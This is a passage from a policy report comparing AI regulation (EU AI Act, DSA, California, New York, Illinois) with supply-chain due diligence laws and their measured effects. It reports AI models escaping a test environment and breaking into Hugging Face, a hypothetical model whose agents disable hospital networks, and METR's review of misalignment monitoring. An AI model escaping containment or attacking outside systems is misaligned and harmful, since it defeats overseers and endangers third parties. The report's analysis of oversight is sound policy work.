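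The signatory then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the model with limits it has set in advance. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For example, the hypothetical developer could set a tier at disabling 50 out of 100 simulated hospital networks without human help. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, because its testers may not have brought out the model's full ability or an attacker may get around the safeguards. With a generous margin, the developer might treat 30 networks as the limit.

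If the developer finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, which could mean delaying the release or withdrawing a model already in use. This requirement goes further than the French judgments against La Poste and TotalEnergies, which did not make any activity depend on the result of a risk assessment. However, the developer chooses the risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

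Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for the release. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can check the signatory's interpretation of the results. The signatory normally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, compared with the five-yearly checks under the CSDDD.

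The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to fix or withdraw it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical developer, the maximum fine is €900 million, the same as under the CSDDD.

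On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Office gained its powers, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. That is enough to question a few developers closely, but 36 people would struggle to repeat the tests that several companies run on every new model.

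The AI Office also depends on developers to tell it about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post". OpenAI may not have broken a rule, since the code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But it is worrying if the regulator learns that a model has attacked another company only when the public does.

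### Impact assessments by organisations that use AI

Article 27 of the AI Act separately requires some organisations that use high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using them. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a national authority of the results.

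Agent Liability's *Interactive tools for EU AI Act compliance* (2026) lists who must carry out this assessment: public bodies, providers of public services, and companies that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, but most private employers are exempt from the assessment. In case B, a ministry that screened applicants with the model would need one, but a supermarket chain with ten times as many applicants would not.

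The ministry might not find the bias anyway. With 1,000 applicants from each group, a test at the usual level of statistical significance would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a difference between rejection rates of 50% and 52%. Separate assessments by each user are a poor way to find a small bias that the same model introduces everywhere it is used.

These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted in July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring. The digital rights network EDRi notes in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the assessments were kept despite pressure to weaken or remove them. EDRi worries about a provision that lets organisations refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the work. An organisation that relies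 on it could examine privacy closely but neglect discrimination.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under these duties. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU.

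Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains that OpenAI must comply by January 2027. It will have to assess each year how its service could affect fundamental rights, elections, public security, children and users' wellbeing, and take measures to reduce the risks. It will also have to pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for breaches of Article 55.

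It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Many conversations do not involve a web search, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the Commission could treat the chat function as outside the search engine. The paper argues that the chat function may still count as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI has to assess. Even if it does not, the model's design and training affect which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them, so a serious assessment of the search function would have to consider the model too.

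The DSA can also apply to a chatbot because it is part of a large platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its chatbot Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The hypothetical developer has no such duties, because it sells access to business customers and does not run a search engine or platform. Counting users makes sense for a law about the spread of information, but it would miss a model with a few thousand customers whose agents could shut down a hospital.

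### California, New York and Illinois

American developers also face state laws that deal only with catastrophic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A California State Assembly analysis describes it as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report before releasing a new model. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries matter because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

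The developer has to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If it changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 15 minutes of the hypothetical developer's revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to have safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

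Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, unlike the other two states' laws, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes this requirement as a first among state laws. An auditor could discover that a developer had skipped tests it had promised to run. But if the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

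### Comparison with a vigilance plan

The table sets these laws beside the French duty of vigilance. The AI Act column assumes that the developer follows the code of practice.

| Part of due diligence | French vigilance law | AI Act, Article 55 | DSA, largest services | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Published risk mapping of serious harm | Systemic risks, including four compulsory ones | Yearly assessment that includes fundamental rights | Catastrophic risk only |
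| Mitigation | Suitable measures, which the company chooses | No release if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | Reasonable and proportionate measures | Measures in the developer's own framework |
| Alert channels | Warning system, set up in consultation with unions | Anonymous channel to the AI Office; no retaliation against staff who report to authorities | Complaints from users | Anonymous internal channel in California |
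| Monitoring | System for checking whether measures work | Continuous monitoring; first incident report within 2 to 15 days | New assessment every year | Incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Outside checks | Courts, at the request of unions, campaign groups and others | AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Commission, independent auditors and researchers | State officials; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
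| Remedies for victims | Damages for harm that compliance would have prevented | No right to compensation | Users can seek compensation | No right to compensation under California's law |

The AI Act is stronger than the French law on almost everything that happens inside the company. A vigilance plan has no equivalent of the measurable tiers, the safety margin or the report developers must send to a regulator before release.

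The French law gives outsiders much more power than the AI Act does, because they can ask a court to order changes to a plan. Under the AI Act, the public has no formal way to complain that a developer has breached Article 55. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool excludes such breaches. Only "downstream providers", companies that build their own AI systems on the developer's model, can submit a formal complaint about them. They have to give their names, and the developer can see the file when it defends itself, so a small company that depends on the model might well decide not to complain.

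Neither Article 55 nor the code gives victims a right to compensation, and the fines go to public funds. Victims must rely on other law, such as negligence or product liability. The developer's risk reports could be strong evidence in such a claim, but the AI Office must not disclose their confidential contents.

### Laws that refer companies to the Charter

Some EU laws oblige companies to consider fundamental rights without explaining what those rights require. *The Lazy Legislature* (Mast and Ollig, 2023) examines two such provisions. The DSA requires online services to have "due regard" to users' Charter rights when they restrict content, and a regulation on terrorist content has similar wording.

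Critics argue that lawmakers are supposed to turn broad constitutional rights into specific rules for each field. A legislature that simply repeats the right and leaves a private company to work out its content could be described as lazy. A duty of "due regard" may also require very little. If the company only has to think about rights, a platform handling millions of posts could add a standard sentence to every decision saying that it had considered the user's rights and reached the same result, and the user would be unable to check whether it had.

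Mast and Ollig do not conclude that such laws are invalid. The Charter does not prevent legislation from extending rights to private parties, and legislators sometimes have good reason to be vague because they cannot foresee every dispute on a platform. Each law has to be judged on its wording and on whether it restricts other people's rights too much.

The same criticism applies to part of the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers to address risks to fundamental rights but does not specify which rights matter most or how much harm is too much. The code answers the complaint about standard sentences by adding a detailed procedure, so developers could not satisfy the AI Office with one line in a report. But it still lets the developer decide how much risk to a right is acceptable. The Act's ban on certain practices, such as unfairly scoring people in ways that threaten their rights, avoids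 this weakness because the legislature itself decided that those practices are unacceptable.

Lawmakers would struggle to write precise rules about dangers they do not yet understand. But they could specify a test and a maximum gap for small differences in hiring, so leaving those choices to companies is much harder to excuse.

### Developers as judges of their own models

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A framework typically names a few dangerous abilities and describes the safeguards the company will adopt if a model acquires them. California's law makes these promises enforceable, and the AI Act's code gives the AI Office a right to see the unredacted framework, but under both, each company writes its own framework.

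Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as compliance. Deciding what "safe" means or when to stop testing requires judgement as well as technical findings, but developers do not have to disclose these decisions as judgements. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would let the AI Office compare companies without forcing them all to choose the same way. The code requires developers to justify their limits, so the choices are not completely hidden. But it defines "best practice" partly by what developers accept, which makes it difficult for a regulator to object if the whole industry tests too little.

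The most detailed outside check on a developer's self-assessment is the *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

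METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The agreement on the conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but much less so about later ones. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will rise as models improve unless the safeguards improve too. Published summaries are also a poor substitute for access to the evidence. Without the withheld examples, a reader of the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. The AI Office can demand such evidence, and Illinois's auditors may be able to, but METR had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation.

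### Staff who raise concerns

Employees are often the first to notice that a company has ignored its own rules. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel for them (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), which contractors, shareholders and managers can also use. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. It also protects staff who work on safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities or to the right people inside the company.

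A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it is to apply such protections. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

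The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public accounts do not settle who is right. A company has legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, such as details that would help someone steal a model, but it could also use a confidentiality rule to punish criticism.

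The dispute also exposes a gap in protections against retaliation. The EU code discourages retaliation against employees who give information to "competent authorities", and it separately prohibits retaliation against outside evaluators for their testing and findings. METR is an evaluator, not an authority, so neither protection clearly covers an employee who shares information with it. California's law has the same gap. Governments want outside evaluators to check developers' work, but they can learn much less if staff risk their jobs by answering questions frankly. A law could protect good-faith communication with approved evaluators and still let companies require secure handling of the most sensitive material.

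### The AI Act and the due diligence directive

Once the CSDDD applies, the hypothetical developer will have duties under both the directive and the AI Act. If the directive conflicts with another EU law that pursues the same objectives and has more extensive or specific obligations, the other law prevails. BIICL's *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, written while Omnibus I was still a proposal, warns that companies may therefore argue that complying with the AI Act is enough.

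That argument should usually fail. Two duties conflict only if a company cannot meet both, and nothing in the AI Act stops a developer from also consulting workers or checking conditions at a data-labelling contractor. BIICL points out that the AI Act does not require companies to engage with workers and their representatives in the way the directive does. The Act also states that it leaves existing EU law on employment and fundamental rights in place.

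Developers would have a better argument where the AI Act has more specific rules for the same task. It would make little sense for two regulators to demand separate tests of whether a model can attack hospitals. A national supervisor under the CSDDD could reasonably accept the AI Office's test and focus on what it leaves out, such as suppliers, consultation and remedies. BIICL wants the Commission to clarify how the laws interact.

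### Cases A and B

These laws are best at addressing dangers like Case A. As a signatory of the code, the hypothetical developer would have to assess the risk of cyberattacks before releasing the model, set limits, and explain to the AI Office why it thought the remaining risk acceptable. If officials doubted the explanation, they could test the agents themselves and restrict the model. No regime based on general rights law gives anyone such direct control over a release. But officials would have to notice the problem among many reports, and the developer might have tested only attacks it already knew about.

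Once the attack began, the developer would have to report it to several governments. Under the code, it would have two days after learning of its model's involvement if the damage to hospital systems was serious and irreversible, and otherwise five days for a serious cyberattack and 10 for a death. California would require a report within 24 hours if patients were in imminent danger. Fast reports could save lives if the authorities used them to warn hospitals that the agents had not yet reached.

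None of this would compensate the families. As under the CSDDD, the largest EU fine would be tiny compared with their losses, and the state fines would be even smaller. The developer's reports might help the families prove negligence if a court ordered their disclosure. But the developer could also use the reports, citing the AI Office's failure to object as evidence of its own reasonable care.

These laws largely do not cover Case B. The three state laws do not apply because a slight bias in hiring falls far short of a catastrophe. Under Article 55, the developer could argue that the bias is not specific to "high-impact capabilities", since much simpler software also discriminates. The counterargument is that a powerful general-purpose model spreads the same bias to thousands of employers at once, and the definition mentions both reach and fundamental rights. The text supports both readings,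 and the developer is the first to decide which to adopt.

The code's rules on incidents offer another route. A developer must report within 15 days of learning that its model has led to a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, which could include the ban on ethnic discrimination in hiring. But a developer that never tests for the bias may never learn of it. The report would go to the AI Office, which would have no duty to tell the rejected applicants.

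From December 2027, the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems should help more. Companies that supply hiring software will have to manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and examine their data for bias. A model's developer will have these duties if it sells the model for use in hiring. If it sells only a general-purpose system, an employer that adapts the system to screen applicants may take on the supplier's duties instead. Thousands of employers could then be responsible for a bias that only the developer has enough data to measure.

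## What is known about whether due diligence laws change company conduct

The AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. For older supply-chain laws, researchers have studied what companies published, what they did differently and, much more rarely, whether the people the laws aim to protect ended up better off. Success by one of these measures does not guarantee success by the others. A US rule on minerals from Congo led more companies to buy from certified suppliers, but the boycott that followed its announcement appears to have raised infant deaths in mining villages.

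### What companies publish

Some companies ignore even the duty to publish a vigilance plan. France has no official list of the companies its vigilance law covers, so two campaign groups, Sherpa and CCFD-Terre Solidaire, compiled their own. In 2021 they identified 263 companies and could not find a plan for 44 of them.

The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. As passed, it allowed a company to comply by stating that it had done nothing, and it set no fines for failing to publish. An independent review for the UK government estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all.

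Companies that do publish reports rarely disclose actual harm. *Mandatory human rights due diligence and corporate disclosure* (2025) compares reports by 30 leading companies in each of France, Germany and Norway. Only one of the French companies and two of the Norwegian ones reported actual harm, although Norway's Transparency Act, in force since 2022, expressly requires companies to do so. The Norwegian energy company Equinor was one exception, reporting that 61 people working under its contracts in 2022 had faced at least one sign of forced labour, such as having to pay a recruitment fee.

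Most of the French and Norwegian reports described procedures. One French plan ran to more than 38,000 words. Companies listed risks such as forced labour without saying where they arose or whom they affected. A company might respond to the risk of child labour with a training programme but give no figures for child labour before or after it. Nobody outside the company could then tell whether the training had worked, and the company may not have known either.

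German companies had to answer a fixed online questionnaire, with follow-up questions about actual harm and complaints. The researchers concluded that only this format was specific enough to help hold companies to account. Their German sample probably makes the law look better than it is, because it includes only companies that had published their reports before the deadline.

In September 2025 Germany's cabinet approved a bill to abolish the questionnaire-based reports. The regulator, BAFA, immediately stopped reviewing them on the government's instructions, according to BAFA's *Reporting obligation*. The chemical industry association VCI welcomed a provision that would abolish the reporting duty retroactively from January 2023, so that companies would not have to file missing reports.

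### Complaints and inspections in Germany

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act has applied since January 2023, at first to companies with at least 3,000 employees and later to those with at least 1,000. Covered companies must analyse every year the risks in their own operations and at their direct suppliers. They must examine indirect suppliers only if they have specific evidence of a problem.

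The Bundestag's *Position der Bundesregierung zum Lieferkettengesetz* (2025), which contains the government's answers to opposition questions, puts the number of companies covered at about 5,200. In August 2025 BAFA had the equivalent of 78 full-time staff working on the supply chain act, or one for every 66 companies. Another Bundestag paper reports that in 2024 BAFA carried out 851 inspections on its own initiative and received 290 complaints. BAFA found that the large majority of companies it inspected were meeting their duties well or very well.

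Those ratings describe how companies carried out their duties, and do not reveal whether workers were any safer. Schufft (2026), in *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?*, offers more direct evidence, drawing on 21 interviews for the campaign groups Germanwatch and Misereor. Among the cases are these:

- A haulage firm owed a lorry driver four months' wages and refused to pay even after Germany's trade union federation intervened. It paid soon after the driver complained to the firm's customers, which the act covered.
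- A German retailer went to court to stop a union representing its staff in Turkey. After the union and its international partners threatened to use the act, the retailer negotiated an agreement that substantially raised pay for almost 1,000 workers.
- Unions on banana plantations in Ecuador and Costa Rica complained to four German supermarket chains. One supplier paid workers money it had withheld, and another stopped using labour brokers. Two of the chains still refused to work out effective measures with the people affected.

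The lorry driver and the plantation unions complained to companies that bought from the employer at fault, while the union in Turkey confronted the retailer directly. All of them knew about a particular wrong and used the act to press a company that could put it right. The act could plausibly work this way whatever the quality of a published report. But Schufft, working on behalf of groups that campaign for such laws, looked for examples of the act succeeding and had no comparison group. Schufft acknowledges that scientific studies are lacking and that nobody can observe most of the harm a preventive law averts. Brot für die Welt's *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a review of the act's first two years, is much less positive about formal complaints to BAFA, which it says lead to hardly any effective remedy.

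The German government also plans to limit penalties. The governing parties agreed to punish only "massive" human rights violations until Germany implements the EU directive. The government interprets "massive" to include any breach of duty that involves an actual violation of a protected right, however minor the right may seem. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could not fine a developer for failing to test its agents until the agents had hurt someone.

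Schufft's interviewees said that some companies had already cut due diligence staff and suspended work with suppliers because the long debate about weakening the German and EU laws had led them to expect the rules to change.

### Disclosure without a duty to act

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 is a useful test of disclosure alone. It requires large manufacturers and retailers to state what they do about forced labour under five headings, including audits and training, but doesn't require them to do any of it. HKU Business School's *Power to the Stakeholders* summarises research by Guoman She on the act's effects, which found that suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15% and that they broke labour laws less often. Some companies dropped bad suppliers, and others took on better ones.

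The effects were stronger where campaign groups monitored the company or socially minded investors held more of its shares. The standard headings also made companies easier to compare. The fall in labour violations suggests that companies did more than rewrite their policies, although a performance score does not show how many workers benefited.

Companies can also respond to disclosure rules by shifting problems to places where they are harder to see. *Migration of Global Supply Chains*, a 2023 conference paper, found that after countries introduced compulsory reporting on environmental, social and governance matters, companies there chose more new suppliers from countries with weaker enforcement and less public information. This is compatible with She's findings, since a company could put pressure on the suppliers that campaigners watch and place new orders elsewhere.

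### The US conflict minerals rule

The most detailed research on how a due diligence law affects people concerns section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2010. The section covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in phones and many other products. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were taxing and extorting miners of these metals, and Congress wanted to cut off that income. The resulting rule requires companies listed in the United States to investigate whether their products contain such minerals from the DRC or its neighbours, and whether armed groups benefited, but it does not ban the minerals.

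Companies filed their first disclosures in 2014, but many had stopped buying from the region long before. Documenting a whole supply chain was expensive, and the DRC produced only a small share of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, so buying elsewhere was easier. In 2011 an electronics industry coalition stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals had not funded the conflict. The DRC's president had also banned artisanal mining (mining by hand with simple tools) in three eastern provinces for six months from September 2010. An estimated 785,000 people in the east had worked as artisanal miners. Gold largely escaped the boycott because it is easy to smuggle.

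#### Infant deaths

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, estimated how the boycott affected children's survival, using a 2013 survey in which mothers reported births and deaths. They compared villages within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine in the area the boycott targeted with villages near such mines outside the area, and with villages inside the area but far from any such mine. Using both comparisons removes the effect of changes that affected all mining villages, such as shifts in world mineral prices, and of changes that affected the whole conflict area, such as general insecurity.

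They conservatively estimate that deaths before the age of one rose 143%, from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. They found no such effect near gold mines, which supports the view that the boycott caused the increase. Mothers near the targeted mines also seem to have obtained fewer health goods, such as bed nets. Deaths rose even around mines that armed groups had not controlled, so the boycott hurt families whose work was not funding a militia.

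Parker and colleagues also asked whether the law could have offset these deaths by reducing fighting in the region. To offset 86 extra deaths per 1,000 births, it would have had to prevent 116 armed clashes near a child's village in the child's first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in the sample lived near that much fighting.

The estimate depends on mothers' memories and a single survey, and it combines the effects of the US law, the Congolese ban and the industry boycott. It also covers a period before any company had filed a disclosure. It is therefore strong evidence about the danger of companies abandoning a region, but much weaker evidence about companies that stay and investigate their suppliers.

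#### Violence

Campaigners had some evidence of success. In one survey of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, armed groups and the Congolese army had left 67% of the sites by 2014. But Parker and Vadheim found in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017) that the law increased looting of civilians and shifted battles towards gold-mining areas. They suggest that an armed group that relies on one mine for income has a reason to keep its miners working, and that it turns to robbery or fights for a gold mine if it loses that income.

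*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) repeated the analysis with more than three times as many mines and data up to 2015. It compared 27 territories affected by the law with 43 others in eastern Congo, before and after July 2010. In an affected territory with the average number of gold mines, the law raised the monthly chance of at least one battle by 44% (from 12.7% to about 18%), of looting by 51% and of violence against civilians by 28%. The paper also found weak evidence that looting fell where there were more tin, tantalum and tungsten mines.

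Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares and compared mining areas in the DRC and its neighbours with other areas from 2010 to 2019. After companies began filing disclosures, conflicts in the mining areas fell by about 35% relative to the other areas. Within eastern Congo, conflicts declined where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, but there was weak evidence that they increased near gold mines.

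Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Baik and colleagues date the law's effect from 2014, because most companies could not trace their minerals before then. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence*, object that companies had changed their behaviour by 2011, so the years just before 2014 are not a proper baseline. Suppose a territory had 10 violent incidents a year before the law, 20 during the boycott and 13 after 2014. Violence after 2014 would be 35% lower than during the boycott but 30% higher than before the law.

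Rockmore and colleagues, who work for the US government, compared the years before July 2010 with the period from then to 2022 and found no reduction in violence. In affected areas with an average number of gold mines, violent incidents became 69% more likely, while the other mines had no clear effect. They note that the conflict database both teams used began to rely heavily on a new local source after 2017, which may have inflated recorded violence. Their result for gold held when they removed incidents that only this source had reported. The change in sources doesn't obviously explain the fall in violence that Baik and colleagues found, since better reporting from Congo should have made violence there appear to rise.

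The two teams also studied different mines, with Baik and colleagues analyzing large industrial sites across Africa and Rockmore and colleagues analyzing artisanal ones, which armed groups can exploit more easily. The case that the law brought peace to eastern Congo is weak, and the evidence of more violence around gold mines is fairly consistent. It is still unclear whether the disclosures themselves helped after 2014, once the damage from the boycott had begun.

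They did change what companies bought. Baik and colleagues found that the share of certified smelters among companies' suppliers gradually rose, and that smelters gained customers after being certified. Companies moved further towards certified smelters when more people downloaded their disclosures, which suggests that they cared about their reputations.

### What compliance costs

More than 1,200 US companies had to file conflict minerals disclosures. Parker and colleagues, citing a 2015 study, put the total cost by 2016 at close to $1 billion, or roughly $830,000 per company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had predicted initial costs of $3 billion to $4 billion. In a survey, companies' most common objection was that these costs made them less competitive.

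Large companies can pass some of the cost of due diligence to suppliers. Mieszkowska's *The Unintended Consequences of the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* cites a survey of 525 facilities that undergo social audits (inspections of working conditions). A typical factory had three to five audits a year and usually paid for them itself, at a total cost of $5,000 to $20,000. For a factory with 200 workers, $20,000 is $100 per worker that could otherwise go to wages or safety.

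*Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)?* (2025), a fact sheet from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), cites a 2025 survey in which only 8% of respondents saw a need to reduce due diligence duties. The survey was by the JARO Institute, which promotes sustainable purchasing, and companies in contact with it may be more sympathetic to such duties than most.

$830,000 would be less than 0.01% of the hypothetical developer's annual turnover of €30 billion. Delaying a profitable model to fix a problem would cost far more, so the developer would have a much stronger reason to resist a duty to act on its findings than a duty to write them down.

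### Cosmetic compliance

Critics call it "cosmetic compliance" when companies produce the documents a law requires without changing the conduct the documents describe. Companies have an incentive to do this because a regulator can check in an afternoon whether a company has a policy, a risk mapping and a complaints channel, but may need months to find out whether a supplier uses forced labour. Admitting to actual harm also exposes a company to lawsuits and bad publicity, while a general statement that forced labour is "a high-priority risk" exposes it to almost none of this.

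Social audits can make the problem worse because they look like evidence. Mieszkowska explains that auditors usually announce their visits and seldom interview workers, and that managers are often present when they do. The supplier generally pays the auditor. A company can therefore collect hundreds of clean audit reports and sincerely believe its suppliers treat people well.

In case B, a frontier developer could similarly rank discrimination as a serious risk, train its engineers to recognise bias and publish the number of people it had trained, without comparing rejection rates. A duty to publish the rejection rates for equally qualified applicants from each group would be much harder to satisfy through paperwork alone.

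Several features of a law seem to counter cosmetic compliance, though the evidence for them varies. One is standard public disclosure, which the Californian and conflict minerals studies suggest helps if people with influence read it. Campaign groups and investors may pay less attention to a developer that sells only to other businesses than to a famous clothing or phone brand.

French courts rejected La Poste's plan as vague, but no study has yet established whether other companies improved their plans as a result. It is too early to measure the effect of liability, since the first award of damages under the French law came only in March 2026. The German cases suggest that a regulator can make companies take complaints more seriously, but BAFA's generally high ratings show that even a well-staffed regulator may be satisfied with good procedures.

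### From supply chains to AI models

The findings apply most directly to a developer's own suppliers. If a developer learned that a contractor in Kenya was underpaying data labellers, it could cancel the contract and move the work to another country. Its next report would look better, but the labellers would lose their income, much as the Congolese miners did.

The hypothetical developer's main risk, though, comes from its own model, which it can examine far more easily than a phone company can examine the mines that supply it. In the first year of conflict minerals disclosures, most companies could not determine where their minerals came from. A developer that hosts its model cannot plausibly claim it was unable to test for the bias in case B. A law that requires specific tests should therefore work better for AI models than for long supply chains.

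Developers that withdraw from risky uses could still cause harm. A developer worried about case A might refuse to serve hospitals instead of building safeguards for them, and one worried about case B might ban its customers from using the model for hiring. Some customers would then turn to a competitor with a weaker model and no bias tests, just as armed groups turned to gold when the other minerals were no longer profitable. A regulator that looked only at the first developer's conduct would conclude that the law had worked.

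In Case A, the harm would also be too rare to measure a law's effect by counting events, a problem none of these studies faced. Stoop and colleagues could compare territories because their data contained 2,748 battles. If a law cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, it would prevent one disaster a century on average, and no before-and-after comparison could detect the difference in time to be useful. Regulators would have to judge the law by indirect signs, such as whether safeguards withstand simulated attacks. Developers produce most of that evidence themselves, which leaves room for cosmetic compliance unless outsiders can repeat the tests or see the underlying data, as METR did in part when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

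## Due diligence and liability when the harm is catastrophic

Due diligence laws are based on the assumption that companies will take enough care if they have to look for harms and pay for those they wrongly fail to prevent. After a catastrophe, a court may struggle to decide whether the developer was at fault, and a developer that loses may be unable to pay. No court has yet dealt with an AI disaster like case A. But people in the United States have sued developers over individual deaths, and families in case A would face many of the same defences.

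### Lawsuits over deaths

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Other families also sued, and in February 2026 a judge coordinated their claims in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

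Most of these families allege negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. The last requires claimants to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software that way.

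A federal judge in Florida took a different view in May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains that the judge reasoned a chatbot can be a product to the extent that the claim concerns its design, such as missing safeguards, and not the ideas it expresses. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The California court has not yet decided the same point about ChatGPT.

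Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. Other developers face lawsuits too. Love (2026), in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, reports that parents in North Carolina sued Google after their 13-year-old daughter discussed suicidal thoughts with its AI for months.

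### Asking a court to halt development

Some claimants want to stop developers before a larger disaster. In September 2026, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

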